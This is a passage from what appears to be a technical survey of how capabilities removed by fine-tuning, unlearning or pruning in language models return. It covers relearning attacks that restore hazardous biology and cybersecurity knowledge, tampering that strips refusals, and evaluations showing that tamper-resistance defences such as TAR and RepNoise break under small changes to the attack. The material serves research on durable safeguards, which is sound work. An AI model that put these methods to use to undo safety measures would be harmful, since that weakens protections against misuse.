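The drop in coding is an example of interference, which can occur when two task vectors change the same weight in opposite directions. If the sibling in the two-weight example had raised the second weight by 0.5, it would have cancelled the narrowed model's change of −0.5, and any ability that depended on either change would suffer. The worst case in these experiments was a merge of WizardLM with a coding model. Before merging, WizardLM solved 36.6% of the coding problems and the coding model solved 23.8%. After a merge with TIES, a method designed to resolve such conflicts,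 the combined model solved none. Simply adding the same two vectors produced a model that solved 31.7%, so whether an ability survives can depend on the merging method.

Addition works best when task vectors are nearly orthogonal, pointing in unrelated directions. The vectors (0.4, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.4) are orthogonal because their dot product, 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, is 0. Ilharco and colleagues found that the CLIP vectors were mostly close to orthogonal, except those for similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition. Merging nearly orthogonal vectors can still have unexpected effects. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the effects of two changes to a neural network don't simply add up, because the network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

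Yu and colleagues reduced the overlap by discarding most of each task vector at random. If they dropped a share p of the changes, they multiplied the remaining ones by

1 / (1 − p)

so that the total effect stayed about the same. At p = 0.9, the surviving changes become ten times larger. If two siblings each keep a random tenth of their changes, only about 1% of the weights receive a change from both. This raised the failed coding merge from 0% to 18.3%, though it made little difference in many other cases.

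Models lost very little of their new skill when 90% of the changes to their weights were removed, and a 70-billion-weight mathematics model did well even with 99% removed. Such a model probably still lacks the other abilities it lost in training, even though nearly all its weights are back at their old values, because the remaining changes are enlarged and keep its internal activations almost the same as before the removal.

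### When the arithmetic works

Interpolation and merging need models that share an ancestor, because two models can do the same job with very different weights, and averaging those weights can destroy the ability. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights (1, 2) and (−1, −2) both double the input, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. Similarly, Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging two large networks that started from separate random weights gives results no better than chance. Fine-tuning usually keeps a model close enough to its parent to avoid this problem.

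Someone who wants to reverse a narrowing should start from the model's immediate parent, because a more distant ancestor may not be close enough. WizardCoder, a coding model, descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, which had been trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. WizardCoder's weights mostly differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 2 as the parent and randomly dropped 10% of the weight changes, WizardCoder's score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to zero.

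The models must also have the same shape, because each operation combines a weight in one model with the weight in the same position in the other. Width and depth pruning remove weights, so if a headline classifier has been cut to half its parent's size, many of the parent's weights have no counterpart in it. Someone who knows exactly which parts are missing could copy them back from the parent, but the result would no longer be the small model.

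Weight pruning sets some weights to zero but leaves the weight matrices the same shape, so the pruned model can still be averaged with its parent. Suppose pruning turns the narrowed model (1.4, 1.5) into (1.4, 0). Averaging this with the parent, (1.0, 2.0), gives (1.2, 1.0), which restores half of the parent's second weight. But averaging also removes the zeros, along with any reduction in storage or computation they provided.

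All of this also requires access to the narrowed model's weights, and a copy of the parent is no substitute for them.

### Does this reactivate the narrowed model or replace it?

Deleting an adapter restores the general abilities without any training, but it also removes the narrow skill, because what remains is the parent model. A measure of relative training effort would make this look like perfect reactivation. If the developer released the parent's weights and the adapter as separate files, the full abilities were always in the release, and the adapter only masked them. If the developer released a merged model, the user has to get the parent from somewhere else, so it is more accurate to say that the user has replaced the narrowed model with its parent.

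The halfway medical model is more than a copy of its parent, since it kept the whole gain on medical questions. But its weights are an equal mix of the narrowed model's and the parent's, so its mathematical ability may come from the parent. Interpolation is therefore poor evidence of what the narrowed model had retained by itself. Retraining and rounding are better tests because they don't bring in the parent's weights. Where the ability came from matters less for practical risk when the parent is public, since anyone can then use the parent directly.

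A recent method restores general abilities while leaving the narrowed model's weights and adapter in place. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, attach a small side network that corrects the model's final activations h:

h_repaired = h + g(x) · h_side

The gate g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. It should be near 1 for general questions and near 0 for the narrow task, so that the model behaves as before on that task. A second network compares the narrowed model's activations with its parent's on 150 general prompts, then generates the side network in one step.

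Tang and colleagues tested this on six models with seven or eight billion weights, fine-tuned on tasks that the side network had not encountered in training. On average, the repaired models reached 93.4% of their parent models' general scores and kept 99.5% of their own scores on the narrow tasks. The side network has only about ten million weights, 0.13% of the full model, far too few to hold a general model's knowledge. Most of the knowledge behind those general scores must therefore still have been usable in the model with its adapter on.

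However, the 93.4% includes whatever the models could still do before the repair, so it doesn't measure how much of the lost ability returned. The method also learned its corrections from labelled examples of general tasks, so some of the improvement may be new learning rather than recovery.

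## Why is recovery often so cheap?

Training on ten general biology texts restored most of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden in a model with seven billion weights, and a side network of ten million weights repaired fine-tuned models of about seven billion. Researchers have offered four main explanations for why so little is needed. Narrowing may move the weights only a short distance, so retraining doesn't have to move them far to bring them back. It may mostly change a few strong directions in the model's activations, which retraining easily reverses. Abilities may share internal machinery, so that training on one repairs another. Or the model may tend to return to its earlier behaviour because it was pretrained on so much data. These explanations overlap, and none covers every kind of recovery.

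### A short way out and a short way back

The usual measure of how far narrowing moved a model is the straight-line distance between its weights and its parent's:

d = √ Σ (θ_narrowed − θ_parent)²

For a parent with the weights (1.0, 2.0) and a narrowed model with (1.4, 1.5), the distance is √(0.4² + 0.5²), or 0.64.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested whether this distance predicts recovery. They used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch, so they could compare every unlearned network with one that had never seen the forgotten pictures. In the main experiment, these were 500 atypical pictures of aeroplanes. Forgetting a typical picture would be hard to measure, because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture.

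The reference network recognised just under half of the 500 pictures. Several unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy to about the same level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned networks for ten more epochs on only the retained pictures, and accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. The same training didn't change the reference network's accuracy, so the retained pictures couldn't have taught the networks to recognise the forgotten ones.

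The methods that failed this way had moved the weights least. Two methods that shrink the weights during unlearning had moved them further and resisted recovery better. To check that distance caused the resistance, the researchers added random noise to every weight, or rewarded the network for moving away from its parent, and then repaired it on the retained pictures. Both changes made recovery much harder but also lowered accuracy on new pictures. Across all the methods, the most resistant networks were the least accurate.

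The study also tested networks along the straight line between the parent's weights and the unlearned network's. Performance held up along the whole line for a method that was easy to reverse, but broke down partway between the parent and the reference network. Distance from the parent predicted resistance to recovery better than this barrier did. A method designed to create a barrier did so without moving the weights very far, and it gave less protection.

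Small displacement is therefore a plausible part of the answer, at least for image classifiers. It can't be the whole answer, because a short distance back to the parent only helps if retraining moves the weights in the right direction. A model with billions of weights can move in billions of directions, and almost none of them lead back to the parent.

### Which weights move

Chen and colleagues argue that the distance a model's weights move is a misleading measure because it ignores which weights moved. In their test on Qwen2.5-14B, random noise moved the weights by 404 units, nearly as far as the 443 units from their pruning method, but removed almost no knowledge.

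They propose a different predictor, the forget-retain alignment gap. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, they calculate its importance to the forgotten material:

F_ij = |W_ij| · (size of input j on forgotten text) / (size of input j on retained text)

Its importance to the retained material, R_ij, uses the same formula with the fraction turned over. If D_ij is the squared change that unlearning made to the weight, then

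gap = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when their large entries fall in different places. Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.5. The first weight's input has size 4 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and these sizes are reversed for the second weight's input. Then F is (2, 0.125) and R is (0.125, 2). Changing only the first weight gives a gap of 0.94, while changing both equally gives a gap of 0.

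One reason to expect this number to predict recovery is that each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its input. If retained text leaves an input near zero, training on that text can hardly move the weights attached to that input, so earlier changes to those weights survive. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the argument is weaker when the retraining data include the forgotten material, which makes those inputs active again.

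They still tested the predictor under that harder condition, on 30 unlearned models. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a larger gap always came with less recovery. The correlation was −0.78 for the gap and −0.36 for distance. Excluding the models made with their own pruning method, which targets exactly these weights, it was −0.74 for the gap and only −0.10 for distance.

The gap mostly separates targeted edits from diffuse ones. On Llama models with one and three billion weights, gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU all had average gaps below 0.0001, compared with more than 0.03 for the pruning method. Among the four, RMU had the largest gap in both models and also the most recovery, although a larger gap should mean less recovery. The gap is therefore little help in choosing between the common methods.

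It suggests why those methods are all fairly easy to reverse. They spread small changes over weights that the model also uses to process ordinary text, so ordinary training can change those weights again.

### Dominant and minor directions

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports a related analysis of activations instead of weights. The researchers recorded the activations of the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on the forgotten text, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on through all 4,096 directions in a layer. The first few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation. The rest are called minor components.

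Let h₀ be the activations before unlearning, h_u those after it and h_r those after retraining. For each direction v_k, the researchers calculated its share of the change and how much of that change retraining reversed:

change share = |(h_u − h₀) · v_k| / Σ_j |(h_u − h₀) · v_j|

recovery ratio = ((h_u − h_r) · v_k) / ((h_u − h₀) · v_k)

Suppose unlearning moves an activation by 10 units along a dominant direction and 1 unit along a minor one. The dominant direction's share of the change is 91%, and the minor direction's is 9%. If retraining moves the activation back by 9.5 units along the dominant direction and 0.2 along the minor one, the recovery ratios are 95% and 20%.

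In the experiments, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Retraining reversed a substantially smaller share of the change in minor components. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and for training adapters instead of the full weights.

They also derive an approximate formula for a direction with variance σ_k² after T steps of retraining, where c is a constant:

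recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

If a dominant direction is 95% restored after 100 steps, a direction with a hundredth of its variance is 3% restored and needs 10,000 steps to reach 95%. Many texts share the dominant directions, so different training examples push the model the same way along them. Minor directions carry details of individual texts, and pushes along them tend to cancel. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear and assumes that the retraining text has the same dominant directions as the forgotten text, so it doesn't predict the effect of retraining on quite different text.

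The researchers tested the explanation by removing some directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning would change the model less along those directions. The table shows accuracy on held-out questions after retraining on the other forgotten facts.

| Directions removed from the loss | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| Middle | 36.9% | 29.3% |
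| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |

Steering unlearning away from the dominant directions helped, as the theory predicts, but the differences were modest and the tests had only about 41 and 29 held-out questions. All three versions included an earlier technique that filters shared directions out of the weight updates. Without that filter, removing the dominant directions from RMU's loss lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining only from 54.6% to 53.9%. In five of six such comparisons, the reduction was less than four points. One likely reason is that the weight changes can still shift activations along the dominant directions even when the loss leaves those directions out.

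Other experiments fit the idea that a few directions account for much of the suppression. Łucki and colleagues restored an RMU model by removing a single direction at each layer, and Palit and colleagues recovered most of the lost facts in OLMo by removing the largest component of each weight change.

### Shared machinery

If several abilities depend on the same features, retraining one can repair the others. The clearest example is wrappers, the small transformations that fine-tuning added in the counting models. Training that bypasses a wrapper for one task may bypass it for every ability the wrapper hides. Skills on unrelated subjects can also share neurons, as the two puzzles did in Michaud and colleagues' networks.

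A standard approximation makes the prediction more exact. Let g_f be the gradient of the model's error on the forgotten text, meaning the list of how fast that error rises as each weight increases, and g_r the same for the retraining text. One small step of plain gradient descent on the retraining text, with learning rate η, changes the error on the forgotten text by about

−η · (g_f · g_r)

If g_f is (3, 4) and g_r is (2, 1), the dot product is 10 and the forgotten text becomes easier to predict. If g_r is (4, −3), the product is 0 and its predictability doesn't change. The formula doesn't include the subject of the retraining text, so retraining should work when the two gradients overlap and fail when they don't, whether or not the texts share a subject.

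*Rethinking Benign Relearning* gives an example of both. The researchers made a Llama 2 model forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then asked it for the full name of the author born in a certain place on a certain date. They retrained copies of the model on one of two sets of questions. The first set was about other facts, such as the same authors' birthplaces, so it contained the missing names. The second set was about other authors' full names, with the same wording as the original question.

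After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about other authors restored some of the names within a few steps, but retraining on questions about the right authors restored none. The gradients of the questions about other authors were also much better aligned with those of the forgotten questions. Retraining seems to have repaired the model's general way of answering this kind of question, which let it retrieve names it had never lost.

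The same paper revisits a benchmark called BLUR, in which models had recovered more after training on text closer to the forgotten subject. However, they had also trained for more steps on the closer texts. With equal steps, most of the advantage of closer texts disappeared, and for the Harry Potter books even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about the novels. But the score measured overlap in wording with the parent model's answers, so some of the gain could come from ordinary phrasing rather than recovered facts.

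Shared machinery could explain why training on school mathematics problems revived hazardous knowledge in one experiment while training on Wikipedia articles failed to in another. The articles may have failed partly because unlearning had already trained those models to process Wikipedia normally. That can't be a general rule, though, because the image classifiers recovered when retrained on the same pictures that unlearning had protected, and recovered slightly less with new pictures of the same kind. The articles may simply have had little gradient overlap with the hazardous text. Testing this would require measuring the overlap before retraining, because an overlap inferred afterwards from the recovery could explain any result.

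### A pull toward the pretraining data

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, describe "elasticity", the tendency of a fine-tuned model to revert toward its pretraining behaviour under further fine-tuning. They derive it by treating the model as a compression program. A model that predicts text better also compresses it better, because a token to which the model assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. For example, a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three.

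A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Saving a little on each token of an enormous dataset is worth more than saving a lot on each token of a small one, so the large dataset takes priority. Ji and colleagues derive that when a small amount of new data disturbs the model, the loss of compression on each older dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

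Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in compression per token, which is inversely proportional to |D|. Two springs joined end to end follow the same law, with stiffness in place of dataset size, so the stiffer spring stretches less. If pretraining used two trillion tokens and safety training used 20 million, the disturbance would do 100,000 times as much damage per token to the safety training as to the pretraining.

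The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. This is a weakness when explaining recovery, because ordinary fine-tuning never revisits the pretraining text, so any pull must come from the weights that pretraining left behind. Ji and colleagues name a different assumption, about how the data are distributed, as their main theoretical limitation.

Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model backward than forward. They saved Llama models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions to imitate later ones and vice versa. Going backward gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 with seven billion weights, one pair of losses was 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward, though other pairs were almost equal. The losses aren't fully comparable, because each also depends on how predictable the imitated text is. If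 the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, that alone would make going backward look easier.

The second experiment trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the first training scored higher at the start, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. A stronger pull would explain the faster fall, but not obviously why the models that started higher finished lower, since a common pull should bring them to about the same place. Larger models and those with more pretraining may also just learn any new behaviour from fewer examples.

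Two papers found effects that data volume alone can't explain. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some training examples, especially those with large gradients, trigger the reversion much more than others. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models fine-tuned for up to 1,024 steps, then trained in reverse until their behaviour returned to its starting level. The models still carried traces of the first training, so they hadn't simply returned to their pretrained state. These traces depended on the length of the first training, and longer training made its effects faster to restore later.

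Elasticity also doesn't easily explain lost abilities, which Ji and colleagues didn't test. Fine-tuning can remove abilities that came from pretraining, as when training on medical questions almost wiped out Qwen3.5-4B's school mathematics score. The theory could still be right, because average compression of the pretraining data may hardly change when a model stops showing one ability. But then it isn't much help in predicting which abilities will return. Easy recovery also doesn't require an enormous first dataset, since the image classifiers had learned from only 50,000 pictures.

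The best evidence for a pull toward pretraining probably comes from Deeb and Roger, who found that, for two of three unlearning methods, facts learned in pretraining came back much more readily than facts learned in fine-tuning. But TOFU's facts about invented authors are also learned in fine-tuning, and retraining restored them in many of Chen and colleagues' models.

### Telling the explanations apart

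| Explanation | Prompts | Retraining | Rounding | Merging with the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small displacement | No clear prediction | Shows that a short way back exists | Explains recovery well | Explains recovery well |
| Dominant directions | Possible if a prompt offsets the shift | Explains recovery from similar text | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Shared machinery | Possible if a prompt activates the old features | Explains recovery from some unrelated text | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
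| Pull toward pretraining | No prediction | Predicts recovery from many kinds of text | No prediction | No prediction |

The best explanation for recovery through rounding or merging is that narrowing changes the model's weights only slightly. Rounding the weights erases small changes. Merging averages the narrowed model's weights with its parent's, and it works when the models on the straight line between the two also perform well, as they did for the image classifiers that were easiest to restore.

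Retraining needs a separate explanation. When Siddiqui and colleagues rounded the weights of those same classifiers, this did not restore the ability to recognize the forgotten pictures at any precision that left the network working, although retraining restored it for nearly all of them. They suggest that rounding undoes unlearning more easily in language models because unlearning there spreads over far more weights and changes each one less.

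Dominant directions and shared machinery may be two descriptions of one cause, since the dominant directions are those that many texts share. But the two explanations lead to different predictions for an unusual retraining text that has little to do with the forgotten material's dominant directions, yet has a gradient that overlaps strongly with the forgotten material's gradient. If shared machinery is the cause, retraining on this text should lead to recovery, whereas the dominant-direction formula gives no reason to expect it.

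A single experiment could test all four explanations. Researchers would make several unlearned models from one parent, all with the same forget score and the same distance from the parent. Some would be changed along dominant directions and others along minor ones. Researchers would then retrain separate copies of each model on text with high gradient overlap, text with almost none, and random samples of the pretraining data.

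If recovery depends on distance, all the models should recover about equally. If it depends on the dominant directions, models changed along minor directions should resist recovery even when the retraining text is close to the forgotten subject. If it depends on shared machinery, the overlap measured in advance should correctly rank the texts by how much recovery they produce. If it depends on a pull toward pretraining, even the text with almost no overlap should produce substantial recovery, and more of it in models that had more pretraining.

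## Can a trained general model be narrowed durably?

A narrowed model often regains general abilities with little retraining because it keeps most of its parent's weights. A developer who wants a restriction to last can train those weights to resist later retraining, or copy the wanted abilities into a new network and discard the old weights. Training for resistance takes less compute, but models that seemed resistant have failed when other researchers changed small details of the test. Copying into a new network has been more durable, though the strongest results come from small models and required a large fraction of the compute used to train the original.

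### Training against simulated attacks

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to make a released model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch. They measure how much the model still helps an attacker who has n training examples:

advantage(n) = best score starting from the released model − best score starting from random weights

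Both starting points get the same search over training settings. A score of zero or below means that pretraining no longer helps the attacker. The relative effort of recovery uses the same comparison but counts training steps instead of examples.

Their method nests one training loop inside another. The inner loop copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop checks how well the copy now does the task and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do worse. The outer loop minimises

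L = L_wanted(θ) − (1/K) · Σ L_harmful(θ_k)

where θ is the current weights, θ_k is the copy after k inner steps, and K is the number of steps. The first term keeps the model good at its intended job.

Ordinary unlearning is based only on how the model performs with its current weights, θ. Suppose two models both score 25% on a hazardous subject, but 50 steps of retraining would raise the first to 60% and the second to only 30%. Ordinary unlearning rates them equally, while the outer loop steers training towards weights like the second model's.

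Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. The wanted task was to identify a person's profession, and the blocked task was to identify their gender. They replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a random network could learn the blocked task from ten examples. After their training, the model learned to identify gender no better than a random network, however much data the attacker had. Training without the inner loop gave no protection, but sixteen inner steps were enough to protect against attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

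The blocked task had only two possible answers, and the attacks used only ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data as the defence. Henderson and colleagues call the work a first step and list larger models and stronger attacks as open problems.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to the eight-billion-weight Llama 3. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that has already been through unlearning. In each of 750 outer steps, it simulates attacks of 64 training steps and minimises

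L = λ_TR · L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where L_TR is low when the attack has failed. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of 64 training steps would be very expensive. TAR therefore calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, mattered greatly. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high prediction error after the attack, the error rose sharply in the attacker's first few steps, then quickly fell back. When they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning predictions spread over many tokens, the simulated attacks eventually failed from start to finish.

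The table compares TAR with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. The scores after retraining are averages over 24 to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. General accuracy is measured on MMLU subjects outside the hazardous field.

| WMDP subject | Parent | RMU before and after retraining | TAR before and after retraining | General accuracy, parent and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
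| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

In biology, the average recovery fraction was 0.17 for TAR and 0.86 for RMU. But an attacker can keep the best of many attempts, so an average understates the risk. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against attacks that trained adapters and against some learning rates that weren't used in its training.

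TAR also lowered general accuracy by 10.6 points on average. The damage may be worse than multiple-choice tests indicate, because the TAR model that Che and colleagues tested wrote very poor answers. TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, the TAR model gave harmful answers in 63.9% of attempts, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3.

### Independent tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions toward random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

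Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on the released model with the original code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. At two learning rates, the most successful of five runs gave almost the same harmfulness score as the unprotected model. Without shuffling, they reproduced the published result, so it was accurate, but only for one order of the examples.

They then ran three of TAR's own test attacks five times each with different random seeds and found the same problem. Both defences were also sensitive to other small changes, such as a different implementation of the same training procedure, slightly altered training settings, or a different prompt format when testing the model afterwards.

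Qi and colleagues examined an earlier claim that TAR could resist as many as 5,000 training steps. A later version of the paper by Tamirisa and colleagues, which cites this criticism, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. That may still deter some people. Qi and colleagues compare such limited claims to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A rating like this is useful as long as nobody reads it as a promise about other tools or longer attacks.

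In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (February 2026) tested much more broadly whether refusals survive tampering. They tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, searching over 40 configurations for each pairing of attack and model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. Without this limit, some models complied with harmful requests but had lost the abilities needed to give useful answers.

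Every model reached at least 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including one made with TAR. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences have lasted only several hundred when other researchers tested them.

Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so TamperBench is weaker evidence against defences that try to remove knowledge. But it shows that a developer's own list of attacks is a poor basis for trusting any defence of this type.

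### Update-matched unlearning

A defence can also pass a retraining test by making the model slow to learn anything. The forgotten material won't return, but the model won't learn a new task that its user needs either. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, October 2026) traces part of this problem to how earlier defences protect useful abilities.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to the right answer to a harmless question, and ordinary fine-tuning would raise this to 80%. A defence that ties the fine-tuned model to its earlier predictions pulls the probability back toward 60%, even though the change was an improvement. Li and colleagues instead apply the same fine-tuning to an undefended copy and use its predictions as the reference, so the target becomes 80%.

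Their method, update-matched unlearning, starts from a model that has been through ordinary unlearning, with weights θ₀. In each round, it retrains a copy of the defended model on the forgotten answers and records the change in the weights, Δ. It then adds Δ to both the defended model θ and the undefended θ₀, and trains the defence to minimise

L = L_forget(θ + Δ) + λ · KL(p_(θ₀+Δ) ‖ p_(θ+Δ))

The KL term compares the two models' predictions on retained material only, so it doesn't protect any forgotten answers that Δ has brought back. The defence itself is an adapter, which the developer merges into the model before release. Li and colleagues choose among the versions saved during training by checking how well each learns to classify news in a short trial.

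The table shows results for a Llama model with three billion weights that was trained with gradient difference to unlearn some of TOFU's fictitious authors. The first three columns measure how closely its answers match the ones it was meant to forget, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both defended versions went through the same selection.

| Version | Before retraining | After retraining on 10% of the forgotten questions | After retraining on general instructions | Accuracy after learning to classify news |
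|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 19.3 | 45.4 | 21.0 | 82.0% |
| Defence with the old reference | 18.6 | 23.9 | 18.6 | 78.9% |
| Update-matched defence | 18.5 | 25.0 | 19.1 | 85.2% |

The two defences resisted recovery about equally. The update-matched model learned the news task better than the undefended model did, while the model with the old reference learned it less well. Across 12 combinations of model, benchmark and unlearning method, update matching lowered the score after retraining on forgotten questions by 28.8 points on average and raised new-task accuracy by 3.5 points.

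These results call for caution, partly because 10% of the 40-question forget set is at most four questions, and an attacker could easily have more. When attackers had 30%, the defended model in the table reached 31.0. The protection also depends on the original unlearning method. For RMU, update matching lowered the score after retraining only from 88.0 to 52.3, so much of the material still came back.

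The models scored 0% on multiple-choice questions about the facts they were retrained to forget in another benchmark, FaithUn, which uses facts about real people. A score this far below chance suggests that the models still knew the answers or had stopped giving valid ones. Either way, a low score after retraining is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they rehearsed only attacks that train an adapter. They tested attacks that train all the weights, but on only one model and one benchmark. These are also the developers' own tests, and the experience with RepNoise and TAR is a reason to wait for independent ones.

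A model that learns slowly under one training setup may learn quickly under another. A developer who keeps a model narrow by weakening its general ability to learn would therefore be relying on attackers not to find a faster setup. The weakening may not otherwise seem like a fault to the developer, since a narrow model such as a headline classifier never has to learn anything else.

### Distilling into a new network

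Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, change the weights themselves instead of training them to resist relearning. Their experiments also show why it isn't enough to make a model behave like one that never learned an ability.

Researchers pretrained a model with about 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and wanted to remove its Korean. For comparison, they pretrained a second model on the English alone, to show how a model that never learned Korean performs. In a parallel experiment, they used models with about 300 million weights that had learned arithmetic, and wanted to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

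Lee and colleagues then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two models' probabilities were nearly the same. They trained a network with random starting weights to do the same. All three models then behaved almost identically, and none could predict Korean well.

When the researchers trained all three models on Korean text for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly. The network that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern. This pattern held at every learning rate the researchers tried, and when they took the best of ten learning rates at each point.

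The Korean training used about eight million tokens, or 0.8% of the Korean text that the bilingual model had seen in pretraining. The arithmetic training used about two million tokens, or 2% of all the pretraining text. An attacker with a larger budget could teach any of these models Korean, so durable narrowing here means only that the attacker gets no head start from using the old model.

A developer who already had a model trained without the unwanted material would have no need to imitate it. Lee and colleagues therefore used a model that had been through ordinary unlearning as the teacher, and distilled it into a randomly initialized network of the same architecture. This method, which they call Unlearn-and-Distill, greatly slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried. In some cases the relearning curve came close to that of the model that had never seen the material.

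The distillation data includes Korean text. With MaxEnt, one of the unlearning methods, the teacher assigns nearly equal probability to every possible token when given Korean. The student learns to match those probabilities instead of predicting the actual next token, so it learns very little Korean from the text.

The main practical advantage of Unlearn-and-Distill over filtering the pretraining data is that it requires far fewer labels. To filter, a developer has to decide whether each document belongs to the unwanted subject. Unlearn-and-Distill required labels for less than 0.01% of the data, enough to make the teacher model unlearn the subject, and could use the rest unlabelled.

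### When the teacher's outputs leak

A fresh student can learn only from the teacher's outputs, so it can pick up anything that unlearning failed to remove from those outputs. After MaxEnt, the arithmetic teacher got 1.3% of multiplication and division problems right and 80% of addition and subtraction problems. After RMU, the figures were 6.8% and 62%. The RMU teacher's student relearned more slowly than its teacher, but the difference was smaller than with MaxEnt. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the RMU model being a poorer teacher.

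Leaks may be hard to spot from the teacher's written answers alone. For example, a student that copied all the probabilities of Ataee and Triantafillou's DPO model might well inherit its mostly intact ranking of the multiple-choice answers. Before distilling, a developer should therefore check both the teacher's probabilities and its written answers on the unwanted subject.

A fresh student would learn some general language and business knowledge from a teacher's written reasoning about headlines, but much less from class names alone.

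### The student's starting weights

The bilingual model and the random network had the same teacher, the same data and nearly the same final behaviour. Only their starting weights differed, so these must explain why the bilingual model relearned Korean so much faster. Training on outputs changes as much of the network as matching the teacher requires and leaves other structure in place.

Companies often distil into a pruned copy of the teacher or its parent model, because this takes less training. The inherited weights gave most of Xu and colleagues' pruned models a lead over models trained from scratch, and such weights could help an attacker in the same way. Lee and colleagues didn't test pruned students, so it is unknown how much of distillation's protection such students would lose.

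They did test starting points between the old weights and random ones. In this variant, called UNDO, the developer damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation from an undamaged copy. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise, β sets the noise's size and α sets how far to move from the old weights. For example, if a weight is 0.40, the noise is 0.50, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.50, or 0.19. With α and β both at 1, the student starts from entirely random weights.

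Higher values of α slowed relearning but made repair take more compute. For Korean, even α = 0.2 gave a noticeable benefit, while the arithmetic models needed about 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less, and just shrinking the weights could also work. Protection therefore seems to grow as the student's starting point keeps less of the old network, which is a reason to expect a pruned student to be better protected than the old model but less protected than a fresh one.

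UNDO also did better in these small models than RepNoise and a method that makes unlearning less sensitive to small weight changes. Those two methods lost much of their protection after 500 steps of relearning.

### The cost of a new start

Lee and colleagues report the training steps their method takes as a share of the steps it would take to train a new model on perfectly filtered data.

| Approach | Approximate training required | Outcome |
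|---|---|---|
| Distil into a random network | 100% of pretraining steps | Relearning close to the filtered model's in the best cases |
| UNDO, strongest setting | 60% to 80% of training a filtered model | About as resistant as the filtered model |
| UNDO, α = 0.6, Korean | 35% of the pretraining data | Partial protection |
| UNDO, α = 0.6, arithmetic | 20% of the pretraining data | Partial protection |
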